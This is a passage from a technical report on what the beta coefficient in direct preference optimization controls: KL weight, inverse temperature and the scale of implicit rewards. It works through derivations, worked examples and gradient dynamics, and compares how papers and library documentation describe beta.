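# What the beta parameter in direct preference optimization controls: KL weight, inverse temperature and the scale of implicit rewards

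## Where beta comes from and where it appears in the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts probability towards responses like the marked one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It replaces a longer pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then optimize the language model against it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

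The DPO loss has one coefficient, beta (β). Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for a summarization task, where they report that they did not meaningfully tune it. Most people read beta as a measure of how close the trained model stays to the model it started from.

β alone does not determine how far a model moves from its starting point. If two teams both use β = 0.1 but one trains at ten times the learning rate, their models may end up at very different distances from where they began. A change in the logged "reward margin" doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the model either. The logging code multiplies the margin by β, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 can increase it fivefold with no change in the model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) also shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose models differ several-fold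 in KL divergence, the usual measure of distance from the starting model. Following β through the derivation helps explain how one coefficient can produce these effects.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The model being trained is called the policy, π_θ. It assigns each response a probability π_θ(y|x), which is the product of the response's token probabilities. In practice, people use the logarithm of this probability, which is the sum of the token log probabilities and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The policy is compared with a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned model that the policy started from.

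To turn "this one is better" into something a computer can optimize, DPO borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, stresses that the scalar reward is a modelling device. Real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement between raters, and the sigmoid treats all of these as noise.

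DPO depends on the fact that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any prediction, because only differences in reward matter.

### From the KL penalty to the loss

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already used. Given some reward, find the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average in the first term runs over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second term is a penalty. For a given prompt, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), again over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two possible responses and the policy splits it 80 to 20, the KL divergence is about 0.19 nats. Rafailov and colleagues give the reasons for having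 a penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in what the policy generates.

This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra then turns the objective for that prompt into

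β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term does not involve the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy. It is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If one of the two equally likely responses from earlier has a reward 1 higher than the other, the best policy produces it 55% of the time with β = 5, 73% of the time with β = 1, and almost always with β = 0.1.

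Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · [log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one and it cancels. What remains contains only log-probabilities, which any language model can supply. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, and writing the trainable policy π_θ in place of the ideal π_r, gives the probability of the observed label. The negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset, is the DPO loss. For one pair it is

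loss = −log σ(βΔ)

with

Δ = [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The rest of this report uses four terms. The **log-ratio** of a response is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which measures how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference. The **log-ratio margin**, Δ, is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and it contains no β. The **implicit reward** is β times the log-ratio, defined up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The **implicit reward margin**, u = βΔ, is the number inside the sigmoid.

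DPO substitutes π_θ for π_r in the reward formula, which holds for a policy that is already optimal. Halfway through training, π_θ is not optimal for the reward behind the labels, but it is optimal for its own implicit reward at every step and for any positive β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that this implicit reward changes as the parameters change, and that the identity does not mean training maximizes some fixed reward. So "the policy solves the KL-penalized problem at β = 0.1" is true of a model no matter how far training has moved it.

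The closed form assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference gives every response some probability, then for every reward, some distribution has an implicit reward that matches it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) starts from the fact that a real network, with a limited number of parameters, can represent only some of those distributions, and therefore only some of the rewards.

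### One pair, worked through

Take a single pair, with these log-probabilities in nats (the numbers are invented, for easy arithmetic):

| Response | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −45 | +3 |
| Rejected | −52 | −50 | −2 |

The policy makes the preferred response about 20 times as likely as the reference does, and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. The log-ratio margin is Δ = 3 − (−2) = 5.

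With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, the margin u is 0.5, the predicted probability of the label is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. With β = 0.5, the same four log-probabilities give implicit rewards of 1.5 and −1.0, a margin of 2.5, a predicted probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. Both cases describe the same model, although every number on a typical dashboard looks better in the second. The loss has the same value for every β only at the start of training, when the policy and reference coincide, Δ is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

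In *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reports that the rewards rose to 15 for chosen responses and fell to −35 for rejected ones, and asks what the numbers mean. The reply correctly describes them as scaled differences of log-probabilities, but interpreting their size also requires knowing the scale, β. If the run used β = 0.1, the log-ratios behind those rewards are 150 and −350 nats, whereas if it used β = 0.5, they are 30 and −70 nats.

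Dividing by β recovers Δ, the difference in log-ratio between two responses that were collected beforehand and that the policy may no longer produce. The KL divergence is instead the average log-ratio over responses the policy itself generates. Measuring how far the model has moved therefore requires sampling from it.

### Four places for one symbol

The derivation leaves β in four positions.

| Where β stands | What it is there | Effect of a larger β, other things fixed |
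|---|---|---|
| E[r] − β · KL | KL weight | The same KL costs more reward |
| π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z | Temperature of the policy formula | A flatter tilt towards high reward |
| σ(βΔ) | Inverse temperature of the preference classifier | A sharper sigmoid: the same Δ gives a more confident prediction |
| β · log-ratio | Unit of the implicit reward | The same log-ratio counts as more reward |

A temperature divides scores before they enter an exponential, so a high temperature flattens the result. An inverse temperature multiplies the scores, so a high value sharpens it. β acts as a temperature in the policy formula, where it divides a reward to give a log-ratio. Solving that formula for the reward turns the division into multiplication, so β acts as an inverse temperature in the loss, where it multiplies a log-ratio to give a reward.

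All four are equal partly because the standard Bradley-Terry model, by convention, sets the scale of the label noise to 1. Kruzhilov allows a general noise scale s, writes the KL weight as λ, and obtains β = λ/s for the coefficient in the loss.

Writers who describe β tend to mention one of the places it appears and leave out the rest. Most describe it as the KL weight. Rafailov and colleagues call β "a parameter controlling the deviation from the base reference policy", and Zhao writes that it "prices movement away from the reference distribution". Zhao's wording is more careful because it says that β penalizes the movement, not that it controls the amount. Lambert makes the strongest claim, that in DPO the KL divergence is "set explicitly by the β parameter". The derivation doesn't support this even for a perfectly optimized policy, because the divergence also depends on the rewards. In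 the example of two equally likely responses, raising the reward gap from 1 to 3 while holding β at 1 increases the KL divergence of the best policy from 0.11 to 0.50 nats.

The word "temperature" causes more confusion, because people use it for β in both exponential formulas. In *SP^2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call β a temperature but write that larger values "sharpen the decision boundary", which is how an inverse temperature behaves. Zhao uses "inverse-temperature" for β in the same position. A comment in the code Rafailov and colleagues published with their paper describes β as both a temperature and the KL weight, calling it the "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty".

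Software documentation repeats this confusion. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, describes β in its code documentation as a "Temperature parameter for the DPO loss", typically between 0.1 and 0.5, and adds: "We ignore the reference model as beta -> 0." An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page carried the same sentence. It makes sense for the KL-penalized objective, where the penalty vanishes as β goes to zero, but it does not describe the DPO loss. In the loss, the reference stays inside Δ, and at β = 0 every pair gets a predicted probability of one half, whatever the policy does. The documentation of EasyDeL, a training library, describes β as a temperature "controlling deviation from reference model" and states that higher values make training "focus more on preference matching", which gives readers conflicting guidance on whether to raise it. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* describes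 β only as "the DPO beta parameter".

Beta's role in setting the unit of the implicit reward gets the least attention in written explanations, although it shows up on every training chart. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is unusual in stating that the coefficient "maps policy log ratios to implicit reward units". Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, a widely used training library, defines the logged rewards as log-probability differences "scaled by beta", which amounts to the same thing. The online course walkinglabs introduces β as "regularization strength" and then suggests training at 0.01 and at 0.5 and comparing the margin curves. If those curves show the logged reward margins, one nat of log-ratio margin appears fifty times higher on the second chart than on the first.

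Authors who agree that β has two roles may not mean the same two. In a remark titled "Two roles of β", Zhao lists the KL coefficient and the scale of the margin in the loss. Kruzhilov lists the inverse of the preference-noise scale and a multiplier on the size of the training updates. Some papers also mix conventions within a page. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(βr) and the implicit reward is the log-ratio divided by β, so β is the reciprocal of the usual β. Substituting that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula would give σ(Δ/β), but the loss printed just below has the standard σ(βΔ). Readers comparing values of β across papers therefore have to check the loss, and preferably the code, before treating two numbers as the same setting.

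## Working out which scale the preference data can fix

Rewards have no natural unit. If someone scores responses from 0 to 10 and later switches to a scale from 0 to 100, every reward becomes ten times larger. Making the KL weight ten times larger as well restores the old balance, and the best policy stays the same. With λ for the KL weight and c for any positive number,

E[c · r] − cλ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = c · (E[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

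Multiplying the objective by a positive constant c does not change which policy maximizes it, so (r, λ) and (cr, cλ) have the same optimal policy. The closed form for that policy also shows this, since it depends on r and λ only through r/λ.

We therefore can't infer the KL weight from a finished policy alone. If the policy's log-ratio margin on some pair is 10 nats, it may be the best policy for a reward gap of 1 with λ = 0.1, or for a gap of 5 with λ = 0.5.

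Unlike adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, multiplying the rewards changes both the preference probabilities and the optimal policy when everything else is held fixed. Doubling a reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the Bradley-Terry probability from 0.73 to 0.88 and, at a fixed λ, doubles the optimal log-ratio margin. Preference labels can determine the reward scale only because the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes a particular amount of noise. Under that assumption, 73% agreement implies a gap of 1 and 88% implies a gap of 2, and enough labels make the two rates easy to distinguish.

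### Adding a noise scale to the labels

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, model the noise in preference labels as differences between annotators. The two responses have true utilities r₁ and r₂. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who choose the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂).

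The word "standard" fixes the unit. If the biases are spread s times as widely, the formula becomes

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ((r_w − r_l)/s)

Sun and colleagues give the same expression for two players in a game and note that the utilities can absorb the constant. This is harmless for a reward model used on its own. They argue that picking the best of several responses requires only the correct ranking, which rescaling the rewards does not change. A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

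Kruzhilov carries the noise scale through the DPO derivation. The optimal policy satisfies r_w − r_l = λΔ, and substituting this gives

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(λΔ/s) = σ(βΔ), with β = λ/s

The DPO loss therefore depends on λ and s only through their ratio. Collecting more labels or sweeping β can't determine λ and s separately, because each value of β is compatible with infinitely many combinations of them. Gaussian noise would replace the sigmoid with a different curve, but the loss would still depend on the same ratio.

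Take a pair with a latent reward gap of 1.

| Noise scale s | Labels favouring the better response | β | KL weight λ = βs | Optimal Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 |

The first two rows have the same KL weight and optimal margin, although their β values differ by a factor of two. The last row shows that the same β can give a different KL weight on a different dataset. A team that carries β = 0.1 over from the noisier dataset to the cleaner one unintentionally halves the KL weight and doubles the optimal margin.

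Public datasets seem to differ in this respect. Kruzhilov describes the preference pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, as comparatively noisy and hard to separate. But weak agreement between annotators could also mean the responses in each pair are closer in quality, since a gap of 1 with s = 2 gives the same label probabilities as a gap of 0.5 with s = 1.

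### What choice modellers do about it

Researchers who study how people choose between a car and a train, or between two brands, have worked with this problem for decades. Their logit models give each option a utility, built from attributes such as price and travel time, and add random noise. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that because utility has no units, dividing the noise by some number is equivalent to multiplying all the utility coefficients by it. Researchers usually set the scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that a scale the data cannot identify still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model to a specific context. In DPO, it matters when someone reuses a β.

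Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, found that marketing researchers were comparing coefficients across datasets without allowing for differences in error variance. Two sources with the same underlying utilities but different error variances must yield coefficients of different size. They propose a test for the relative scale of two datasets. The same idea works for preference labels if two groups of annotators judge the same pairs and differ only in noise, because one group's log-odds will then be a constant multiple of the other's. If the multiple is 2, the first group is half as noisy, and its dataset needs twice the β to have the same KL weight as the other. This comparison recovers the ratio of the two noise scales, but not either scale alone.

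Much depends on the assumption that the groups differ only in noise. Hess and Train show that models built to estimate differences in noise between people also capture every other source of correlated tastes. In their example, people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to attractive financing, with a correlation of 0.3 between the coefficients. Part of the correlation may come from differences in how consistently people choose, and part from some people liking both offers, but no analysis of the choices can determine how much comes from each. Likewise, an annotator whose labels respond twice as strongly to accuracy and tone as another's may be less erratic, or may care twice as much about both.

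Pooling annotators with different noise levels also means that no single noise scale fits all the labels. Suppose half the annotators have a noise scale of s = 0.5 and half have s = 2. On a pair with a reward gap of 1, 75% of the labels favour the better response, which a single noise scale of 0.90 would explain. On a pair with a gap of 3, 91% do, which would need a noise scale of 1.31, but standard DPO applies one β to both pairs.

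Fixing the scale requires a constraint from outside the preference labels. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how a user weighs several known reward functions, using only the user's choices between pairs of outputs. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and they rescale the reward differences so that none exceeds 1. These constraints fix the size of the reward, so they can estimate a temperature for the choices separately. Without a temperature, their model could not predict more than 73% agreement on any pair.

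DPO has no such constraint. Requiring a policy's probabilities to sum to one fixes only the additive constant in the implicit reward. Reading β as a KL weight therefore requires a reward with a meaningful unit. Suppose a team trusts its rubric scores as the reward and finds that when two responses differ by one point, the higher-scoring one wins 62% of comparisons, which is log-odds of 0.5. Then s is 2 points. If the team would give up 0.2 points of average score to save one nat of KL divergence, λ is 0.2 and β should be λ/s = 0.1.

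### What the loss fixes at its optimum

The labels do determine one quantity, the implicit reward margin. Suppose annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and the dataset contains labels in both directions in that proportion. Taking Δ as the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂, the average loss on the pair is

−p · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ)

Its derivative with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − p). Setting this to zero gives σ(βΔ) = p, or

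βΔ* = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference, and it contains no β. The result requires that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the reference gives every response some probability, that the policy can take any form, and that training reaches the optimum. Under those conditions, changing β leaves the implicit reward margin unchanged and rescales the log-ratio margin by 1/β. If the logged implicit reward margin shifts when β changes, at least one of the conditions has failed.

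Consider two responses that the reference produces equally often, with 73% of annotators preferring the first. The log-odds are 1.

| β | Implicit reward margin | Δ (nats) | How often the policy gives the preferred response | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, a common default, the same mild preference leads the policy to produce the less popular response only about once in 22,000 samples. The labels and the model's prediction of what annotators will choose are the same in every row.

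When β falls from 1 to 0.1, the log-ratio margin Δ grows tenfold but the KL divergence grows only sixfold. Δ can grow without limit, but with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), which it reaches when the policy always gives the same response.

A margin of 10 nats is a change relative to the reference, so it does not always make the preferred response more likely than the other. If the other response's log-probability is 15 nats higher under the reference, which can easily happen between two long texts, it is still 5 nats higher under the optimal policy at β = 0.1.

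### How the KL divergence depends on beta

The common reading of β, that a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference, is correct for optimal policies with a fixed reward. In the standard case, where s = 1 and β equals the KL weight, the proof takes a few lines. Write t = 1/β, so that the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(t · r). For one prompt, its KL divergence from the reference is

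KL = t · E[r] − log Z

where the average runs over responses from the policy. As t grows, log Z changes at the rate E[r], and E[r] changes at the rate Var(r), the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to t is therefore E[r] + t · Var(r) − E[r], which leaves t · Var(r). Since t changes with β at the rate −1/β²,

dKL/dβ = −Var(r)/β³

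A variance is never negative, so the KL divergence of the optimal policy never increases as β increases. It stays constant only if every response the policy can give has the same reward.

The formula also shows that the effect of changing β depends on its starting value. For the two responses in the table, halving β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.22 nats of KL divergence, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds less than a thousandth of a nat. At the lower values the policy almost always gives one answer, so the variance of its reward is close to zero. When β is large compared with the reward gaps, the variance is close to its value under the reference policy, and the KL divergence is approximately Var(r)/(2β²). Doubling β then cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter and the log-ratio margin to half.

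The comparisons above apply only to optimal policies for the same reward, so they don't establish an ordering between policies trained on different datasets, or between runs that stop before the optimum.

### One label per pair

The optimum above relies on knowing that 73% of annotators prefer one response to the other. Preference datasets rarely contain that information. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset compares each response with only one other, and only once. The observed preference rate for every pair is then 100%, whatever the true rate is.

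A pair with a single label has an observed preference rate of 100%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The loss on that pair is −log σ(βΔ), which keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite margin is optimal at any β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make this their main objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the reward gap must be infinite under the Bradley-Terry model, and the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, however strong the KL penalty. In the two-response example, the best policy would have a KL divergence of log 2 at both β = 0.1 and β = 100.

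They add that this can happen even when the true preference is not certain. In their example, a true preference of 80% appears as 100% in a small sample. Three labels on such a pair will all favour the better response about half the time. A single label is always unanimous, and a fifth of the time it favours the worse response, in which case the unconstrained optimum gives the better response zero probability.

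Even without complete certainty, log-odds rise steeply as agreement nears 100%. Going from 50% to 73% agreement adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does going from 99% to 99.6%. At β = 0.1, each of these increases adds 10 nats to the margin.

RLHF with a separate reward model has the same infinite target in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this causes less trouble in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the labels. Its reward gaps stay finite, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, IPO, partly for this reason.

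Their argument applies in full only to a policy that can treat every pair separately, but a language model shares its parameters across pairs. If it has to give 100 similar comparisons the same margin, and 73 of the labels point one way, the best margin for that group is again finite, at log-odds of about 1. How much sharing helps depends on how many of the labels the network can fit at once. When it can fit all of them, the loss has no minimum, and the final margin depends on when training stops.

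Label smoothing restores a finite target. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed a version in 2023 that treats each label as wrong with some probability ε. The loss for one pair becomes

−(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ)

Kruzhilov gives its derivative with respect to Δ as β(σ(βΔ) − (1 − ε)). For ε below one half, it is zero at

Δ* = log((1 − ε)/ε) / β

With ε = 0.1, the target is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.4 nats at β = 0.5. With ε = 0.01, it is 46 and 9.2 nats. The target is again inversely proportional to β, but the developer now chooses the numerator. A pair that 55% of annotators would agree on gets the same target as one that 99% would agree on, because a single label doesn't show how many would agree. Using ε = 0.01 with β = 0.21 gives the same 22-nat target as ε = 0.1 with β = 0.1, so comparing β between smoothed runs requires checking ε as well.

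### Models that cannot express every reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* analyzes DPO when the network can represent only some distributions over responses. For a given β, the network can then produce only a limited set of implicit rewards. DPO selects the one whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by the KL divergence for each pair and weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. If the true reward is in the set, DPO finds it. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs people happened to compare, even with unlimited labels.

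The set of implicit rewards a network can represent can depend on β, since each reward is β times a log-ratio that the network can reach. Suppose a network can't push the log-ratio margin on some pair beyond 5 nats. At β = 0.1 its implicit reward margin is at most 0.5, so it can't predict more than 62% agreement and can't fit a 73% preference. At β = 0.5 the limit is 2.5, or 92% agreement, and the same network can fit the preference exactly. The implicit reward margin at the optimum therefore changes with β, unlike for unrestricted policies.

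This dependence fades as β grows. A large β requires only small log-ratios, and a network's log-ratios are nearly linear in its parameters when the parameters move only slightly. The set of expressible rewards is then close to a plane through zero, which stays the same when every point in it is multiplied by β. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* derives its main results in this regime, with β much greater than 1. When reward gaps are around 1, common settings such as β = 0.1 are far outside this regime, because the optimal log-ratio margins are around 10 nats.

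In some cases no value of β helps. The paper's example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, a reference policy that gives each a probability of 1/3, and a trained policy with a single parameter θ. The trained policy's probabilities for the three responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Almost all of the comparisons are between the first and third responses. To fit their reward gap of 1, DPO has to set βθ close to 1, which makes the second response less likely even though it is the best of the three. At β = 1 its probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85. Other values of β change how far the policy moves but not its direction, so the average reward stays below 2. Collecting equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs reverses the sign of θ and makes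 the best response the most likely.

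## Predicting what a change of beta does to a training run

The formulas so far describe policies at the optimum of the DPO loss. A real run stops when its schedule ends, which may be before it reaches an optimum, and if each pair has only one label, there may be no finite optimum. To predict how a different β will affect a run, we need to know how β changes the individual training steps.

### The two factors that contain beta

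The loss on one pair is −log σ(u), with u = βΔ. Its derivative with respect to u is −σ(−u). Since u changes β times as fast as Δ, the chain rule gives

∂loss/∂Δ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The minus sign means that gradient descent raises Δ. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters has one more factor, the gradient of Δ. Because the reference model is frozen, this factor is the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) minus that of log π_θ(y_l|x), and it does not contain β explicitly.

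The first factor, β, sets the size of the first steps, because every pair starts at Δ = 0, where the sigmoid equals one half and the gradient with respect to Δ has size β/2. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the same starting weight of one half for a simplified policy whose log-ratio margins are linear in its parameters.

The sigmoid determines when a pair stops contributing. It falls to a tenth of its starting value when u reaches 2.9, which takes a margin of 29 nats at β = 0.1 and 5.9 nats at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues describe this factor as a weight that is higher when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, and they consider it important because a simpler baseline without it produced summaries that kept repeating one word.

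Multiplying the two factors gives the size of the gradient with respect to Δ:

| Δ (nats) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies a pair's gradient by five at the start of training, leaves it almost unchanged when the log-ratio margin is 5 nats, and divides it by eight at 10 nats. A slightly larger β strengthens the gradient if u, the margin multiplied by β, is below about 1.28, and weakens it if u is above that. This threshold is the solution of u · σ(u) = 1, where the model gives the label a probability of about 78%.

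A weight on the loss can't reproduce this pattern, because it multiplies the gradient by the same number at every margin. He et al. give each pair its own β and prove that no set of fixed weights with a single shared β can match the resulting gradients when the margins take at least three distinct nonzero values.

Kruzhilov shows that the gradient has the prefactor β for any loss of the form −log F(βΔ), where F is the cumulative distribution of the label noise, and not only for the sigmoid. With Gaussian noise, the initial gradient is about 1.6 times as large as with the sigmoid, but still proportional to β. The initial gradient of IPO, the squared loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, instead has size 1/β, so training starts faster with a smaller β.

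### Whether a smaller or a larger beta moves the policy further

Most guides associate a small β with large changes to the model. According to Hugging Face's trainer documentation, a lower β lets the model deviate more from the reference, and Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* page calls a higher β "more conservative". The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* associates smaller values with "more assertive policy updates".

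He and colleagues write the opposite, that larger values of β enforce "stronger updates", while smaller ones give softer updates and "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". EasyDeL describes a higher β as focusing training on preference matching, which is closer to this view.

The two accounts describe different stages of training. A larger β gives larger gradients at the start, and a smaller β lets a pair keep contributing to the gradient until it reaches a larger margin.

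A calculation for a single pair shows when one effect overtakes the other. Let g be the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the parameters. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η raises Δ by about η · g² · β · σ(−βΔ). The square appears because g affects both how far the parameters move and how much Δ responds. If g stays constant, integrating over the run gives a formula that Kruzhilov also derives:

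Δ + (e^(βΔ) − 1)/β = βK

Here K is g² times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so it measures how much training the pair receives.

| Amount of training K | Δ at β = 0.1 | Δ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 15.6 |

The run with β = 0.5 has the larger margin until K reaches about 190, when both margins are 7.6 nats. After that, the run with β = 0.1 has the larger margin, and the gap keeps growing.

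He and colleagues are therefore right that a small β anchors the policy more tightly early in a run with plain gradient descent, and in a run that stops there, but they are wrong about long runs. The standard reading is right for long runs and for optimal policies with the same reward. The survey's wording is wrong about early updates, because a smaller β weakens them under plain gradient descent.

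*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that increasing β in SimPO strengthens the gradient on pairs the model ranks wrongly and weakens it on pairs that are already well separated. SimPO is a related method that has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. In the paper's example, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 0.5 still contributes at β = 5 but has almost stopped contributing at β = 10. Without SimPO's target margin, the gradient formula gives 0.38 at β = 5 and 0.07 at β = 10.

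In SimPO, some pairs can have positive margins and others negative ones from the first step, because a model may already assign a higher average log-probability to the rejected response. In DPO, every log-ratio margin starts at zero, so a negative margin can appear only during training, for example when an update on one pair lowers the margin of another. A larger β then produces a stronger corrective gradient on the second pair.

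The survey also reports that pairs with a large reward gap need a larger β to avoid "overly aggressive updates". It attributes this to *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which raises β as the gap grows. The gradient formula supports that explanation only for pairs with u above about 1.28. Below that value, a slightly larger β makes the update stronger.

### Kruzhilov's runs with plain gradient descent

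Kruzhilov fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the preference pairs in HelpSteer3. The optimizer was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter by the learning rate times its average gradient over a batch of pairs. Every run had a peak learning rate of 0.0002, and β was 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 or 0.01.

At the first logged step, the average gradient size was proportional to β to within about 2% over this 20-fold range. This mainly checks the code, since proportionality follows from the formula when the models are identical.

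The trained models provide a stronger test. Their final KL divergence from the reference was 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The divergence was largest at the intermediate value, so it did not rise or fall steadily with β over this range.

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model of stopping. Suppose a pair stops moving once the size of its gradient with respect to Δ falls to some tolerance τ. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) = τ and solving for Δ gives

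Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The gradient is largest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the gradient is never above the tolerance and the pair doesn't move at all. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it the final margin rises quickly, peaks near β = 4.6τ, and then falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β. With τ = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimates, the model gives these values:

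| β | β/τ | Final Δ (nats) | u = βΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0018 | 3 | 385 | 0.69 |
| 0.00276 | 4.6 | 464 | 1.28 |
| 0.006 | 10 | 366 | 2.20 |
| 0.06 | 100 | 77 | 4.60 |

The peak is at u ≈ 1.28, where a larger β also stops strengthening a pair's gradient. Raising β towards the peak increases the margin at which the gradient falls to the tolerance, and raising it past the peak reduces that margin.

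These margins are upper bounds for a single idealized pair. The average margins Kruzhilov measured on validation data are much lower, at 152 nats near the peak. Kruzhilov fits the model to them by multiplying the whole predicted curve by a free constant, whose fitted value is about 0.35. The model therefore predicts how the margin varies with β, but not how large it is.

### What the stopping tolerance represents

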